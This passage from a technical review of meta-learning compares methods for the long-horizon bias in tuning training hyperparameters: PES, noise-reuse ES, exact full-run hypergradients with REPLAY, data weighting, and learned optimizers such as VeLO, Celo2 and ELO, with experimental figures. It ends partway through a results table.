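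Influence balancing has a smooth meta-objective, so it tests only for bias. Vicol and colleagues built another toy problem with a jagged meta-objective. The outer loop tuned the initial and final learning rates of a linear schedule for a 100-step run, using 10-step segments and 100 copies. Truncated backpropagation and UORO got stuck in the jagged regions, and so did RTRL despite its exact gradients. Truncated ES got further because it smooths the objective, but its bias kept it from the best region. PES found a substantially better solution than any of them.

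### Schedules, a learned optimizer and a swimming robot

The team also tested the methods on a real network, using Wu and colleagues' decay schedule for MNIST. The outer loop tuned the initial learning rate and the decay exponent to minimize the summed training loss over $T = 5{,}000$ steps, with 1,000 copies and a perturbation scale of $\sigma = 0.1$ in log space. The team split the run into either 500 segments of 10 steps or 50 segments of 100 steps. Truncated ES converged to a poor region of the meta-loss surface, while PES found the correct one. PES also succeeded when the meta-objective was validation accuracy.

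One PES update with 10-step segments took 10,000 inner steps, as many as two full runs. Plain ES on full runs would need 5 million steps per update with the same number of copies. However, PES finds the best schedule for 5,000 steps, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that this schedule may be a poor choice for a much longer run.

The learned optimizer resembled the one from Metz and colleagues in design. Its inner task was to train a classifier with two hidden layers of 128 units on CIFAR-10 for $T = 1{,}000$ steps, split into 250 segments of 4 steps. The meta-objective was the average training loss, and the team tuned the outer learning rate separately for PES and truncated ES. PES reached lower losses and gave more consistent results across random starting points. This shows that truncation bias hurts performance on a realistic task, but the experiment didn't compare the learned optimizer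 with hand-designed ones.

In the Swimmer task, the meta-parameters were the weights of a linear controller for a simulated swimming robot. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and PES used segments of 100 steps with 10 pairs of opposite perturbations. Truncated ES failed, but PES performed as well as ES on full episodes and needed slightly fewer simulation steps in total. The difference was small because both methods need many simulated steps to average out the noise. The main advantage of PES here is that it can update the controller ten times per episode.

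PES also beat random search and truncated ES at tuning 29 settings of a deeper classifier, including the number of units in each layer. That experiment used 10 copies for runs of 1,000 steps, so PES doesn't always need hundreds.

Most of these experiments used the sum or average of the losses as the objective. In another test, the team targeted the final loss instead, written as a sum of differences as in the first section. Computing the loss on all the training data after every segment would have taken a lot of computation, so they measured it on one random batch, kept fixed throughout each run. PES can therefore optimize the final loss, which is usually what designers want, but only if they choose it as the objective.

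### Keeping one perturbation for the whole run

PES draws a new perturbation every time it updates the meta-parameters. In *Variance-Reduced Gradient Estimation via Noise-Reuse in Online Evolution Strategies*, Li, Harrison and colleagues (2023) pointed out that an outer loop can keep the same perturbation for several segments in a row while still updating after each one. They analyzed all such schemes under an assumption that covers quadratic meta-objectives and proved that the variance is lowest when each copy keeps one perturbation for the entire run. They call this method noise-reuse evolution strategies (NRES).

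The algorithm is simpler than PES because it doesn't need a running sum. Each copy draws $\varepsilon$ once, at the start of the run, keeps its own state as in PES, and multiplies every segment's loss by that $\varepsilon$. In the two-segment example, the total loss changes by $-\varepsilon$. Multiplying this change by $\varepsilon$ and dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives an estimate with mean −1 and variance 2, compared with 14 for PES.

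PES varies each segment independently, which in effect measures the separate effects of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ before adding them. The outer loop uses only the sum, and measuring the sum directly avoids the additional variance from measuring each effect separately. Li and colleagues show that this additional variance depends on how much the separate effects differ, so it is large when short-term and long-term effects have opposite signs. Truncation is also most likely to reverse the sign of the gradient in these cases.

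Reusing the perturbation changes the smoothed objective. NRES estimates the gradient of the objective that plain ES uses on full runs, where one perturbation applies throughout. In the two-step quadratic example, the NRES estimate averages −1.512 and the PES estimate averages −1.476, while the true derivative is −1.458. Each method is unbiased for its own smoothed objective, but in this example NRES is less noisy and slightly further from the true derivative.

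The experiments support the variance result on less idealized problems. Li and colleagues trained a learned optimizer with 1,762 weights to fit a small classifier to images of clothing in runs of 1,000 steps. PES took about 5 times as long as NRES to reach a loss that NRES reached early in outer training, and ES on full runs took about 9 times as long. Truncated ES did not reach that loss. Each NRES update used 200 inner steps in total, fewer than the 1,000 in a full run.

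They also trained linear controllers for Swimmer and for Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with episodes of 1,000 steps. Truncated ES failed on both. PES was slower than NRES on Swimmer and did not solve Half Cheetah. ES on full episodes took 10 times as long as NRES on Swimmer and 60 times as long on Half Cheetah, which is the largest speed-up they claim. Both figures count only sequential steps and assume perfect parallelism, so they don't measure the saving in total computation.

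NRES can also have lower variance than ES on full runs for the same number of inner steps. Full-run ES uses a whole run for one pair of perturbations, while NRES can spread the same steps over many pairs, each working on a different part of the run. The proof of lower variance assumes that the gradients of the losses in different parts of the run point in broadly similar directions. Li and colleagues expect this condition to hold in many applications, and their measurements on the learned optimizer support this. The condition fails in the two-segment example, where the two losses have gradients of +1 and −2.

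Vicol, Kolter and Swersky (2023) independently arrived at a very similar algorithm in *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single*. They compare methods over a complete run. On a quadratic meta-objective, ES-Single has a variance of $(P+1)\lVert g \rVert^2$, the same as full-run ES, regardless of the number of segments. Its variance was also constant on the character-prediction task, where PES had slightly lower variance with 10 to 100 segments but higher variance with more.

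The difference was largest on influence balancing. The run in that task never ends, so PES never resets its sums and its variance keeps growing. PES needed 1,000 copies, while ES-Single performed well with 4. Truncated backpropagation with segments of 100 steps moved $\theta$ in the right direction in the 2021 paper but in the wrong direction in the 2023 experiments. The task's definition suggests that the result is sensitive at this length because, once the state has settled, the truncated gradient changes sign at a segment length of about 110 steps.

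On the MNIST schedule, ES-Single performed about as well as PES but was more stable near the optimum, where PES sometimes drifted away. Vicol, Kolter and Swersky then trained a learned optimizer on 5,000-step runs split into 10-step segments. Truncated ES failed because it was biased. PES was unbiased but did poorly because of its variance with 500 segments per run, and ES-Single did much better. PES had worked with 4-step segments in the 2021 experiment, but those runs had half as many segments.

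Like PES, NRES and ES-Single have hysteresis and a variance that grows in proportion to the number of meta-parameters. Li and colleagues leave hysteresis out of their theory and knew of only one earlier convergence analysis that includes it. They saw little effect from it in their experiments, where NRES outperformed full-run ES, which has no hysteresis. When the meta-objective is smooth and differentiable, they recommend ordinary gradient methods over any form of ES.

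PES is still used to meta-train learned optimizers. *Celo2* (2026) uses it and attributes better training dynamics to the frequent updates. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, however, describes meta-training as still biased toward short unrolls. PES cannot correct this bias if the runs themselves are short.

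## Exact gradients through a whole training run

PES and its successors use short segments and produce noisy gradient estimates. Differentiating through the entire run instead removes truncation but brings back the memory problem from the first section.

Maclaurin and colleagues avoided most of the storage by running training backwards. Gradient descent with momentum $\gamma$ keeps a velocity $v$ and updates

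$$v_{t+1} = \gamma v_t - (1-\gamma)\, g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha v_{t+1} .$$

Starting from the final weights and velocity, a computer can subtract $\alpha v_{t+1}$ to recover $w_t$, recompute the gradient there and solve for $v_t$. Solving for $v_t$ means dividing by $\gamma$, which magnifies rounding errors at every step until the reversed run ends far from where training began. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each forward step discards about 0.15 bits per weight, so Maclaurin and colleagues stored just those bits instead of a 32-bit number. This solved the memory problem, but high learning rates still made training chaotic and its gradient uninformative, so the team started from low rates and stopped the outer loop when the meta-gradient began to grow.

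### Carrying derivatives forward

The derivatives of the weights with respect to the hyperparameters can also be computed forward, alongside training, as in real-time recurrent learning. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, compared this forward mode with backpropagation and noted that the two differ in running time and memory use. Forward mode doesn't need to store the training history, but it has to store and update a separate set of derivatives for every hyperparameter.

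Micaelli and Storkey (2020), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization Over Long Horizons*, used forward-mode differentiation to tune the learning rate, momentum and weight decay through runs of about 10,000 steps. They describe this as the first demonstration that non-greedy gradient-based tuning can work over long horizons. Wu and colleagues had already differentiated through full MNIST runs, but only with respect to the two parameters of a fixed learning-rate decay formula.

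A more flexible schedule could have a separate learning rate for every step. Let $g_t$ now stand for the derivative of the final validation loss with respect to the rate at step $t$. This derivative is very noisy, and Micaelli and Storkey traced most of the noise to the order of the batches and the random initial weights. Averaging over many complete runs would remove the noise but take too much compute, so they averaged the derivatives over neighboring steps of one run.

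They did this by making each block of $W$ steps share one learning rate. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to the shared rate is the sum of the $g_t$ in the block, and dividing by $W$ gives their average. Sharing also saves memory, since a schedule with ten blocks needs only ten sets of derivatives.

### What sharing gains and costs

Suppose that the $g_t$ have an average variance of $V$, that the correlation between any two of them is at most $c$, and that their true means change by at most $\epsilon$ from one step to the next. Micaelli and Storkey prove that the mean squared error of the shared estimate is at most

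$$\frac{1 + c\,(W-1)}{W}\, V + \epsilon^2\, \frac{W^2 - 1}{12} .$$

The first term is the remaining noise. If the errors are independent, a block of 50 steps cuts the variance to a fiftieth. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.2, the variance falls only to about a fifth, and longer blocks barely reduce it further.

The second term comes from treating all steps in the block alike. If the means change by a constant amount per step, they form $W$ equally spaced values, and this term equals their variance. Suppose a block's first half needs a higher learning rate and its second half a lower one, so the true derivative rises from −1 to +1 across the block. The average is then zero, and the outer loop leaves the rate unchanged although it is wrong almost everywhere. A shorter block would fix this but average out less noise.

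Micaelli and Storkey measured the error on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, by repeating a 250-step run with 100 random seeds. Blocks of 50 steps gave the lowest error. With their measured values of $V \approx 0.25$ and $\epsilon \approx 0.08$, the bound gives blocks of about 6 steps at most. The difference is probably because $\epsilon$ is the largest change anywhere in the run, and the means drift more slowly elsewhere. The bound is therefore a poor guide to block length, although it does explain the trade-off.

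For runs of about 500 steps, one-step greedy tuning gave learning rates that were too small. Tuning a separate rate for each step with exact full-run derivatives worked on MNIST but gave rates that were far too high on SVHN. When each block of about 50 steps shared one rate, the same method produced a schedule that beat a reasonable cosine schedule on SVHN. Noise alone caused the failure without sharing, since the tuning used the full horizon and its gradient had no truncation bias.

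Their outer loop also used only the sign of the meta-gradient to decide which way to move each hyperparameter. It moved each one by a fixed amount, which it halved whenever the sign flipped. This helps when only the size of the meta-gradient is a problem, as in Wang and colleagues' quadratic, but not when the sign is random.

### Results on CIFAR-10

In the main test, Micaelli and Storkey trained a 16-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs. All hyperparameters started at zero, and the outer loop converged in about 10 steps. For the comparison with other methods, they tuned seven learning rates, one momentum value and one weight decay value. Their reference was the best of 135 standard settings, which reached 89.2 per cent test accuracy.

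Their method matched the reference after about 3 hours on one graphics processor. BOHB, a black-box method that combines a statistical model of the settings with many shortened trials, took 60 hours to do the same. Random search and two other black-box methods had not matched the reference after 100 hours. Baydin and colleagues' greedy hypergradient descent was about as fast as their method, but its final accuracy was roughly 10 percentage points lower.

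Micaelli and Storkey's method was twenty times as fast as BOHB partly because they ran some of the outer steps on only 10 epochs, which cut the time from about 10 hours to 3. With full-length runs throughout, it would have been about six times as fast, though BOHB also used short runs. They clipped the products with the Hessian, so the derivatives weren't strictly exact. They also deliberately searched wide ranges, including negative learning rates, which makes random trials less likely to succeed. The method's accuracy advantage over greedy tuning is harder to dismiss, although the greedy method had to start from zero or random initial values rather than the hand-tuned ones that usually help it.

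### Replaying a run

Forward mode becomes impractical with many hyperparameters. For the CIFAR-10 network, a 12-gigabyte GPU could hold about 1,000. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) returns to backpropagation, which handles any number of meta-parameters in one backward pass, and reduces its memory use by recomputing states.

Their algorithm, REPLAY, requires deterministic training, with the order of the data and all other randomness fixed. It divides the run into $k$ parts and stores only the state at the start of each. Beginning with the last part, it reruns training from the stored state, divides that part into $k$ smaller ones in the same way, and keeps subdividing the last of these until it holds $k$ consecutive states. It backpropagates through those states, deletes them and moves to the preceding stretch.

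For $T$ steps, this requires storing on the order of $k \log_k T$ states and making $1 + \log_k T$ passes through training. With $T = 10{,}000$ and $k = 10$, that means storing around 40 states instead of 10,000, but running the training steps five times. Differentiating a gradient step also takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. Engstrom and colleagues used REPLAY on models with up to 2 billion weights.

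Implicit differentiation, a family of methods that uses fewer computing resources, assumes that training has reached a minimum and calculates how that minimum moves when the loss changes. It works for weight decay, which is part of the loss, but it can't tune a learning rate, which affects the path to the minimum without changing where the minimum lies.

### Making training smooth enough

Exact meta-gradients of ordinary training routines were mostly useless, and many were infinite. Metz and colleagues had smoothed a jagged meta-objective by averaging it over random perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues instead changed the training routine until its outcome responded smoothly to the meta-parameters. They call such a routine metasmooth.

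Their formal definition measures how fast the slope of the meta-objective changes along a chosen direction. In practice they use a simpler score based on three training runs. One run uses the original meta-parameters $z$, and the others shift them by $h$ and $2h$ in a random direction. If $\theta^{(0)}$, $\theta^{(1)}$ and $\theta^{(2)}$ are the final weights, the score is

$$\hat S = \sum_i \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}\; \mathrm{sign}\big(\theta^{(1)}_i - \theta^{(0)}_i\big)\; \mathrm{sign}\big(\theta^{(2)}_i - \theta^{(1)}_i\big), \qquad d_i = \big|\theta^{(2)}_i - \theta^{(0)}_i\big| .$$

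A weight that moves the same way in both shifts counts positively, and one that reverses counts negatively. Suppose one weight ends at 1, 2 and 4 in the three runs and another ends at 1, 3 and 2. Their values of $d$ are 3 and 1, so the score is $(3 - 1)/4 = 0.5$. A score of 1 means no weight reversed.

Engstrom and colleagues tried a fixed set of changes on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and kept the combination with the highest smoothness score. Larger batches and wider networks affected smoothness, but the crucial changes were placing batch normalization before the activation functions instead of after them and scaling down the network's final output. Scaling down the output probably lowers the curvature of the loss, which would keep more of the factors $I - \alpha H_j$ from exceeding 1. The smoothest routines were nearly as accurate as the best ones, and the score strongly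 predicted how well meta-gradients could change the validation loss. However, the score covers only one random direction at one setting, so a high score does not guarantee smoothness elsewhere.

This fix also changes the objective, because the outer loop now optimizes for the smooth routine instead of the standard one. In one experiment, Engstrom and colleagues used meta-gradients to corrupt 2.5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images so that the trained network would perform as badly as possible. Accuracy fell from about 92 to 78 per cent under the smooth routine. It fell from 92.8 to 82.6 per cent when they trained a network on the same images with a standard routine, so a little under three quarters of the effect carried over.

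### Schedules and data selection

To tune a learning-rate schedule for CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues set the rate at evenly spaced points and interpolated between them. They started from a poor constant rate and, like Micaelli and Storkey, used only the signs of the meta-gradient. After 50 outer steps, the schedule matched the best of more than 1,000 schedules from a grid search. But each outer step took several times as much computation as a training run, and the steps had to run one after another, whereas a grid search can run in parallel. They advise against using the method to tune a handful of well-studied hyperparameters.

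Exact gradients were more useful for choosing training data, where there can be one meta-parameter per example. The outer loop computes how the final loss on a target task would change if one training step gave an example slightly more weight. Then, for a random selection of examples, it adds one copy of each example whose extra weight would lower the loss and removes one copy of each whose extra weight would raise it.

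On DataComp-small, a benchmark for selecting image-and-text data, this improved on the previous best method by about as much as that method had improved on no filtering. On a language model with 2 billion weights, selecting instruction-tuning data this way raised accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks from 35.2 per cent with all the data to 36.7, and on a test of general knowledge from 41.2 to 42.5. A competing selection method reached 35.2 and 41.8. The outer loop showed signs of overfitting, since it adjusted 270,679 counts using only a handful of examples from the target tasks.

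### Weighting data over a few steps

Most data-weighting methods use much shorter unrolls. With a single inner step, the derivative of the held-out loss with respect to an example's weight is $-\alpha\, g_{\text{val}} \cdot g_i$, where $g_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient on the held-out data and $g_i$ is the gradient on the example. This is almost the same inner product as in hypergradient descent, and it can be just as biased toward short-term gains.

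In the two-direction quadratic from the second section, the steep and flat directions each contribute 0.5 to the initial loss, but their gradients are 10 and 1. An example that improves only the steep direction therefore gets 100 times as much credit as one that improves only the flat direction. Over a noiseless run of 200 steps at a rate of 0.001, practically all the credit would go to the flat-direction example, because the steep error disappears early even if the steep-direction example gets slightly less weight.

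Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) nevertheless got good results with two inner steps in *DataRater*. DataRater is a small language model that scores pieces of text, and its scores set the weight of each piece within a batch. Calian and colleagues trained it on eight inner models of 400 million parameters each, which they periodically restarted so that the scores would reflect different stages of training. They then discarded the lowest-scoring text and trained new models on the rest.

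For a model with 1 billion weights, filtering reduced the computation needed to match the unfiltered baseline by up to 46.6 per cent, after accounting for the computation used to filter. Training DataRater took another 58.4 per cent of the computation for one such model, so the method saves computation overall only if several models, or much larger ones, use the filtered data. Filtering also improved final performance, which purely greedy selection would not be expected to do. The gains were large on loosely filtered text and small on a dataset that was already clean.

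Calian and colleagues report in a footnote that they tested horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 inner steps and found that two worked about as well as more. Eight steps are still a tiny part of a training run, so the test can't rule out a benefit from hundreds. Much of the text that DataRater rejected, such as garbled encodings and long stretches of whitespace, was also bad for training at any horizon, so a short one could be enough to detect it. The same applies to the wrongly labeled digits in Shaban and colleagues' experiment, where five steps of backpropagation did nearly as well as 100.

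*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to metagradient descent, gives further evidence that short horizons do harm. The researchers weighted training data for reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would prefer them. They computed each meta-gradient over the full run, a tenth of it or a twentieth of it, and scored the model on the target data at the end of each segment. Shorter segments allow more frequent updates for the same computation. But performance fell significantly when they shortened the segments to a few steps, and they suggest that this may partly explain earlier negative results with data weighting.

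This doesn't contradict the DataRater footnote, because performance could be flat between one and eight steps and still improve with many more. The tasks also differed, since DataRater's held-out text came from the same source as its training text, while Driss and colleagues aimed at specialized targets. On science and mathematics questions, their weighting reached a test loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best method that selects data by estimating each example's influence.

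Very short unrolls are still used with the new tools. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) uses Engstrom and colleagues' meta-gradients to reward a model for generating useful training data, and in one variant computes them from a single training step.

### From schedules to whole optimizers

None of these full-run experiments trained a learned optimizer, and their methods would not transfer easily to one. For an optimizer with 1,000 weights, forward mode runs into the storage problem described in the previous section. REPLAY avoids this problem but needs a smooth training routine, which Engstrom and colleagues could choose before the outer loop started. With a learned optimizer, each outer update changes the routine, and an untrained optimizer can behave chaotically no matter how smooth the network is.

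Sharing parameters across steps doesn't solve this either. A learned optimizer uses the same weights at every step, so its meta-gradient already averages over the whole run, yet Metz and colleagues found that the meta-gradient's variance exploded. This is probably because the terms for all the early steps are multiplied by the same later factors $I - \alpha H_j$, so their errors grow together. In Micaelli and Storkey's bound, this corresponds to a high correlation $c$, which means that averaging removes little of the noise.

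## Learned optimizers run past the horizon they were trained on

Designers of a learned optimizer can avoid truncation without exact gradients if they have enough compute to run every practice problem to the end. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) did this in *VeLO* at a far greater scale than anyone before them. VeLO, short for "versatile learned optimizer", was meant to train any network without tuning. Training it took about 4,000 TPU-months, using between 1,000 and 4,000 of Google's machine-learning chips (TPUs) for roughly four weeks.

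### Complete runs and a final-loss objective

VeLO's meta-objective was the training loss at the end of the run. The team estimated its gradient with plain evolution strategies on complete runs, which they preferred to PES because the method was simpler, needed less communication between machines and made the final loss easier to target. They found that targeting the final loss gave lower losses than targeting the usual average over the run. With this target, the loss could also level off for a while or, in extreme cases, rise before it fell.

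The combined meta-gradient was still not exact. Losses on different tasks have very different scales, so the team rescaled each task's meta-gradient to length one before averaging over tasks. They acknowledge that this leaves no well-defined meta-objective, and that with noisy losses the outer loop can even move in the wrong direction. For example, if a task's estimate for a single meta-parameter is −1 three times out of four and +9 the fourth time, the average is +1.5 before rescaling but −0.5 after. In practice the method worked better than the alternatives they tried.

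VeLO runs a 512-unit recurrent network for each block of weights in the inner network. Each recurrent network takes as input summary statistics of the gradients, the training loss and the fraction of the run completed, and sets the parameters of a tiny second network that computes the updates. The user has to specify the planned number of steps at the start.

This input allowed VeLO to learn a schedule. In three small networks, the update size rose quickly at first and then decayed gradually. In runs of 1,000 to 10,000 steps, the loss dropped sharply just before the end, whatever the length. Nobody had programmed this behavior, and it is the opposite of the greedy schedule. On about half of 83 small test problems trained for 10,000 steps, VeLO was more than four times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate. On more than 85 per cent of the 83 problems, it beat the best of 1,000 settings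 of a stronger variant of Adam.

### Beyond 200,000 steps

For most of VeLO's meta-training, the inner runs lasted between 200 and 20,000 steps. When the team noticed that the optimizer did badly on longer problems, they raised the maximum to 200,000 for the last phase. This slowed meta-training considerably but greatly improved long runs. Even so, VeLO's performance relative to other optimizers got worse as runs approached 200,000 steps and kept getting worse beyond that.

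The clearest case was a network that predicts the energies of inorganic crystals. With 46,000 steps, VeLO beat a tuned baseline that ran for 184,000, and it stayed far ahead in runs of up to about 150,000 steps. At 200,000 steps or more, it fell behind the baseline and did worse than it had in shorter runs. In another experiment, the team increased the batch size to 65,000 examples to keep long training runs within VeLO's step limit.

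One likely cause of this decline, which neither a short meta-objective nor truncation can explain, is that runs near the length limit were rare in meta-training. The team drew run lengths from a log-uniform distribution between 200 and 200,000 steps, so half of all draws are below about 6,300, only 10 per cent exceed 100,000 and 4 per cent exceed 150,000. The team also sampled fast tasks more often than slow ones. VeLO may therefore have had little training on the last quarter of its nominal range.

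Beyond 200,000 steps it had none. The fraction of the run completed still goes from 0 to 1 in a longer run, so that input stays within the range covered by meta-training. Other inputs, such as the gradients and their running averages, may take values late in a very long run that never occurred in meta-training.

VeLO also fell behind tuned baselines on models with more than about 500 million parameters. On an 8-billion-parameter language model, it did worse at every step count than an untuned baseline that used a quarter of the batch size. Large models usually have long training runs too, so a failure on a large model doesn't by itself show that the horizon was the cause.

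### Continuing a finished run

People often extend a finished training run, for instance to adapt a model to new data. VeLO performs badly when this happens, even if the total number of steps is far below 200,000. Metz and colleagues trained 620 tasks for 20,000 steps in two parts, switching at a random point around the middle, and compared four ways of starting the second part.

The simplest option was to keep running VeLO past the planned number of steps. This gave the highest final loss in 52 per cent of the experiments, and in the runs the team examined more closely, the loss tended to diverge slowly. Resetting the optimizer completely was the next worst option. It often caused a large jump in the loss, probably because every meta-training run had started from random weights, so VeLO had never started from a fresh state on a trained network. The loss also jumped when VeLO took over from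 another optimizer.

The best method kept VeLO's internal state and raised the planned total to the combined length of both parts. It beat the other ways of continuing in 49 per cent of the experiments. A single uninterrupted run had only a small advantage over it, doing better in 54 per cent. Most of the damage therefore came from giving the optimizer an input it had never received, and changing that input could largely repair it.

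### An independent test

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) tested VeLO on four tasks from the MLCommons benchmark for training algorithms: classifying images, reconstructing medical scans, predicting molecular properties and predicting ad clicks. They compared it with five standard optimizers at default settings.

Rezk and colleagues first varied the planned number of steps, setting it to either 100 or 75 per cent of what VeLO could complete in the allowed time. On the molecular task, VeLO reached the target training performance with the full number but not with the smaller one. They describe it as too greedy with the smaller number because it converged quickly to a poor solution. On the advertising task, VeLO reached the target in time only with the smaller number. They conclude that VeLO does have a hyperparameter that needs tuning. VeLO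 lets the user choose the horizon instead of fixing a short one, but the wrong choice can bring back the greedy behavior.

After a fixed number of steps, VeLO had the lowest training loss only on the molecular task. On image classification, its training loss was 0.105, while plain Adam reached 0.047. The benchmark also scores speed, based on how long each optimizer takes to reach a target, and an optimizer that is always the fastest scores 1. Measured by computing time, Adam scored 1.00 on the training targets and VeLO scored 0.19.

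VeLO did better on validation than the paper's summary implies, with a time score of 0.71 compared with 0.49 for the best standard optimizer. Rezk and colleagues suggest that VeLO benefited from fitting the training data less well, since several of these tasks are prone to overfitting.

The speed score also favors optimizers that finish early. Rezk and colleagues set each target by the best typical performance after 75 per cent of the budget, and the schedules for Adam and its variants ended at about that point. When VeLO is given the full number of steps, its sharpest drop in loss tends to come at the end. When they gave it 75 per cent of that number instead, its validation score by number of steps rose from 0.39 to 0.59, compared with 0.50 for Adam.

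The original paper also used MLCommons tasks, and VeLO matched or beat the best of 20 tuned Adam runs on five of the six. The exception was the molecular task, the only one on which Rezk and colleagues found that VeLO had the lowest training loss. The two comparisons used different Adam settings, which probably explains some of the disagreement. Neither comparison provides much evidence about extrapolation to longer runs. The independent test used budgets of 7,000 to 150,000 steps, all within VeLO's meta-training range, so its failures there were on new tasks rather than longer runs.

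### Celo2 and the hand-set schedule

*Celo2* was meta-trained in 4.5 hours on one graphics processor, while VeLO's meta-training took roughly 650,000 times as many chip-hours on different hardware. Celo2's inner runs lasted between 100 and 2,000 steps, and its meta-objective was the average loss. It still trained an image classifier stably for 50,000 steps, 25 times its longest run in meta-training, although by the argument of the previous sections an optimizer trained this way should have a severe short-horizon bias.

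The explanation lies largely in what the learned part is allowed to decide. For each weight, a network with two hidden layers of eight units reads the gradient, the weight and several running averages. It outputs one number, and the outputs for a weight matrix form a proposed update. Celo2 then orthogonalizes this matrix, which roughly equalizes the strength of its principal directions, and rescales it to a fixed average size. The update is

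$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\, u_t - \eta_t \lambda\, w_t ,$$

where $u_t$ is the rescaled proposal, $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay and $\eta_t$ is a learning rate that the user sets. In the large experiments, $\eta_t$ rose during a short warmup and then followed a cosine decay to zero. The team tried seven peak rates for each task.

The hand-set schedule therefore removes most of the long-horizon decision from the learned part. Celo2's network can't shrink the steps early, as a greedy schedule does, because the rescaling cancels any change in overall size. The network also doesn't receive the step number. It could still favor directions that reduce the loss quickly, but orthogonalization limits this by preventing a few strong directions from dominating the update.

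Tests in *Celo2* support this reading. In a version of the optimizer without orthogonalization, rescaling its output lowered the validation loss of a 30-million-parameter language model from 3.961 to 3.812. The loss rose to 3.900 when the optimizer's network also had an output for the size of each weight's update. *Celo2* also reports that an earlier version, Celo, which learned the schedule as well, failed to generalize to large tasks.

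In the 50,000-step test, Celo2 reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half the steps and also beat AdamW, a common version of Adam with weight decay. The comparison with VeLO is not quite even, because Celo2's peak learning rate was tuned on the task and VeLO ran without tuning. Celo2 also remained stable and outperformed AdamW on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters.

One variant of Celo2 differs from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer, only in orthogonalizing the learned proposal instead of the momentum. On GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, this variant ended at a validation loss of 3.3559 and Muon at 3.3564. Celo2 had the lower loss for most of the run, but the learned part made almost no difference at the end. One would expect meta-training on the average loss to produce this pattern, though a single task is weak evidence that it did.

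### Why most meta-training steps are early ones

*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* keeps the low-compute meta-training tasks and tries to expose the optimizer to much longer runs. Its method, ELO, changes where runs begin rather than relying on the gradually increasing horizon described earlier, which the paper uses as a baseline.

The standard log-uniform distribution assigns a run length $N$ the density

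$$p(N) = \frac{1}{N \ln(N_{\max}/N_{\min})} .$$

With lengths between 100 and 10,000 steps, the share of runs longer than 5,000 steps is $\ln 2/\ln 100$, or about 15 per cent, and half of all runs end before step 1,000. Inner steps are also concentrated early, because every run has to pass through the early steps. About a third of all inner steps fall in the first 1,000, and only about 15 per cent come after step 5,000.

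Once the optimizer handles the beginning of training well, each new run from random weights uses most of its computation on steps from which the optimizer can learn little more. Longer runs would reach the later steps, but each would have to repeat the early ones first.

### Restarting where the loss begins to rise

ELO saves a state from an ongoing run and starts later runs from there. To choose the state, it computes a difficulty score at each step,

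$$V_n = \max\big(0,\; V_{n-1} + \ell_n - \ell_{n-1}\big), \qquad V_0 = 0,$$

where $\ell_n$ is the inner loss. Worked out over a run, this is simply how far the loss has risen above its lowest value so far. If the losses are 1.0, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0, the scores are 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, so the most difficult point is the fifth. ELO stores the state from 50 steps before that point, the length of one segment, so that the next run passes through the start of the trouble. If the run began less than 50 steps earlier, it stores the initial state of the run.

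The buffer holds only one state. Each new run starts from it with probability 0.8 and from random weights otherwise, which gives an average of five runs between fresh starts. Individual runs last between 100 and 2,000 steps, but a chain of them can go much further. Increasing the probability of starting from the buffer from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the furthest step reached in meta-training from 5,153 to 91,221.

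Restarts alone made meta-training unstable. Early in meta-training, the optimizer still makes poor updates, and their effects accumulate over a long chain until the inner loss grows exponentially. The meta-gradient is then mostly noise. PES probably adds to the problem, because its variance can grow with the number of segments, which rises from 40 in a 2,000-step run to at least 400 in a chain that reaches step 20,000.

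### Imitating AdamW or Muon

To keep the long runs stable, ELO combines the learned optimizer with a hand-designed one, which the paper calls the expert. At every inner step, both propose an update, $\Delta^{E}$ from the expert and $\Delta^{O}$ from the learned optimizer, and the weights move by a mixture:

$$w_{n+1} = w_n + (1-\beta)\,\Delta^{E} + \beta\,\Delta^{O} .$$

The mixing weight $\beta$, the learned optimizer's share of each step, rises linearly from 0 to 1 over meta-training, with the expert supplying the rest. The score shifts in the same proportion from how closely the learned optimizer imitates the expert to the loss on the task. The imitation score adds 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two updates, weighted by 0.7, to the difference between their lengths, weighted by 0.3. Weighting direction and length separately worked better than penalizing the squared difference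 between the updates.

At the start, $\beta$ is 0 and the learned optimizer has no influence on the inner weights, so each of its proposals can be scored immediately and independently of its earlier ones. Imitation thus replaces the long-horizon problem with a one-step problem whose answers come from an optimizer already known to work in long runs. As $\beta$ rises, later losses depend more on the learned optimizer's earlier proposals, and the long-horizon problem gradually returns.

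The team tested ELO on Celo2 and on an older learned optimizer, small_fc, which processes each weight separately and sets both the direction and the size of its update. AdamW was the better expert for small_fc, and Muon was better for Celo2. Celo2 already contains Muon's orthogonalization, so its network can reproduce Muon just by outputting something close to the momentum.

### Training large models after practicing on tiny ones

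All the learned optimizers were meta-trained on the same tasks, in which a network with one hidden layer of 32 units classified 8×8-pixel images from four standard datasets. Meta-training ran for 100,000 outer updates, and PES estimated the meta-gradients over 50-step segments. On an H100 GPU, this took 6 hours and 25 minutes for Celo2 with ELO and 5 hours and 11 minutes without it. ELO increased the time for small_fc by 36 per cent, so optimizers trained for the same number of outer updates did not use the same amount of computation.

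The team then trained two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, on ImageNet for 50,000 steps. The table gives validation accuracy in per cent.

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.88 | 74.16 |
| small_fc | 65.36 | 31.77 |
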